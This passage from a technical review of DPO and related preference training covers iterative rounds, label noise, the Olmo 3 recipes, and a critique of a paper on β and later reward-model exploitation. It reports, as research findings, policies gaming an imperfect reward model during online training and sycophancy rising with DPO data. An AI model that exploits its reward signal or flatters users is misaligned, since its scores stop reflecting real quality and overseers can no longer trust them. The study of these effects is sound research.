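DPOP's results are less relevant to overoptimisation than those for importance weights. Nguyen and colleagues tracked quality under importance weights as the policy moved away from the reference, whereas Sun reports DPOP's scores only for finished models. DPOP is also designed to push the policy away from the reference policy's most likely answer. It could therefore produce a better model at its best setting and still decline in quality sooner with further training.

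### Collecting fresh comparisons

In iterative DPO, each round of training uses newly labelled responses from the latest policy. That policy usually becomes the next reference policy as well, which removes the original limit on distance. If the reward stayed the same, three rounds of exact optimisation would give

π₃(y) = π_ref(y) exp( 3r(y) / β ) / Z

This is also the best policy for a single round with a third of the original β.

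Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, tested how label errors affect this process. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues for three rounds. A 13-billion-parameter reward model labelled the new responses, and the researchers flipped some labels at random in every round. The table gives win rates against the supervised starting model, as judged by GPT-4.1-nano.

| Labels flipped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
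|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% |

Quality rose in every round when no labels were flipped, but with 10% flipped it fell by 1.8 points between the second and third rounds. That drop is smaller than the standard error of the difference, which is about 2.2 points for the 1,000 test prompts. The evidence from another dataset, UltraFeedback, is stronger, as the win rate on 1,000 prompts fell from 57.4% to 51.1% between the same two rounds.

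Fu and Xue's remedy is to average the parameters of all the policies so far, with weights learned from preference data, and use the result as the reference in place of the latest policy. In the third round, this raised the win rate from 59.7% to 68.4% with 10% of labels flipped, and from 63.9% to 70.8% with none flipped. The gain with no flipped labels suggests that the method does more than cancel label errors. Including earlier policies may also keep the reference closer to the starting point.

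DPO is not reliable at every setting, even when it trains on a policy's own responses. In the loudspeaker experiment, Stylianou and colleagues also tried DPO after online training with GRPO. They built the pairs from the trained policy's answers and added the best answers from their reward map where the policy had missed them.

Across ten combinations of model size and number of sampled answers, the extra DPO stage raised the average reward in four and lowered it in six. The best combination improved from 0.52 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, and averaged 0.58 over four runs. Another fell from 0.50 to 0.27.

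### Recent training recipes

The *Olmo 3* report describes how one team limited preference training. For its reasoning models, the team prepared comparisons for 200,000 prompts and trained for at most one epoch. They tuned the number of comparisons along with the learning rate, because experiments with the chat version had shown that stopping early was important. They chose between checkpoints using benchmarks and then informal tests of the model's behaviour.

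The team used DPO mainly to improve reasoning. Further supervised training on answers from Qwen3-32B made the model worse, but pairing those answers with much weaker ones from Qwen3-0.6B provided a useful contrast. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the average score on ten benchmarks rose from 70.1 after supervised training to 72.7 after DPO. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 74.1, compared with 71.9 without DPO. Each figure comes from a single run.

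Some abilities declined while the average improved. The same model's score for following precise instructions fell from 77.9% to 75.9% after DPO, though the full reinforcement learning run later raised it to 88.2%. In the 32-billion-parameter chat model, DPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 42.2% to 69.7%, but the safety score fell from 92.1% to 88.9%. The best amount of preference training therefore depends on which abilities matter most. As noted earlier, sycophancy in OLMo 3 7B also grew with the size of the DPO dataset, which is another reason for caution.

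The later online stage could overoptimise too. When the team trained only on instruction-following tasks, scores on those tasks rose while AlpacaEval scores fell. Training on a mixture of tasks avoided this trade-off.

Other developers add a safeguard to the loss itself. Shi and colleagues report that the developers of Llama 3.1 and Nvidia's Nemotron added a supervised loss on preferred responses to stabilise preference training.

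### Does stricter offline training worsen later exploitation?

*Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) argues that a larger β in DPO makes the policy less varied, and that later online training then exploits the reward model faster. Developers might expect a large β to make the online stage safer, since the policy starts that stage closer to responses like those the reward model was trained on.

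Researchers trained Qwen3-14B with DPO on UltraFeedback at three values of β. They then trained each policy online on school mathematics problems, using as the reward the average score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models also trained on UltraFeedback. The share of correct final answers served as the gold standard.

Sahoo and colleagues measured exploitation by dividing the reward score and the accuracy by the absolute values of their starting levels, then subtracting the scaled accuracy from the scaled reward. They added up this gap over the online run, counting only the periods when it was positive.

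| β | Total positive gap | Disagreement between reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

The total rises with β, and the paper reports a p-value below 0.05 for this trend. Three values cannot support that figure, because they have only six possible orders and chance alone would produce a perfect increasing order one time in six. The paper recommends a β of about 1.08 based on a fitted curve with three adjustable constants and three data points. The curve therefore fits exactly by construction, as Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge.

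The measure of exploitation is also doubtful. The gap was negative for most of training, meaning the scaled reward score was below the scaled accuracy, whereas exploitation should push the reward score above the accuracy. With the smallest β, the gap fell as low as −3 million. A starting accuracy of zero could explain this, because the formula adds only about 10⁻⁷ to the denominator, so a later accuracy of 36% would be scaled to 3 million. The gap would then be negative whenever the model answered any question correctly, and the smallest β would look safe regardless of how much exploitation occurred.

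The proposed mechanism has little support either. Entropy after DPO was between 0.81 and 0.82 at all three values of β. During online training, it rose slightly for the policy with the largest β and fell slightly for the one with the smallest. According to the paper's main text, entropy falls as β rises, but the proof in its appendix gives the opposite result. The paper's conclusion attributes the exploitation to responses outside the reward models' training data, but the policy's responses were closer to those data at the largest β.

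The strength of the penalty in the online stage also increased with β, so even a reliable difference between the three policies could have come from the online settings instead of the offline training. A better test would use the same online penalty throughout, repeat each condition several times and report accuracy directly.
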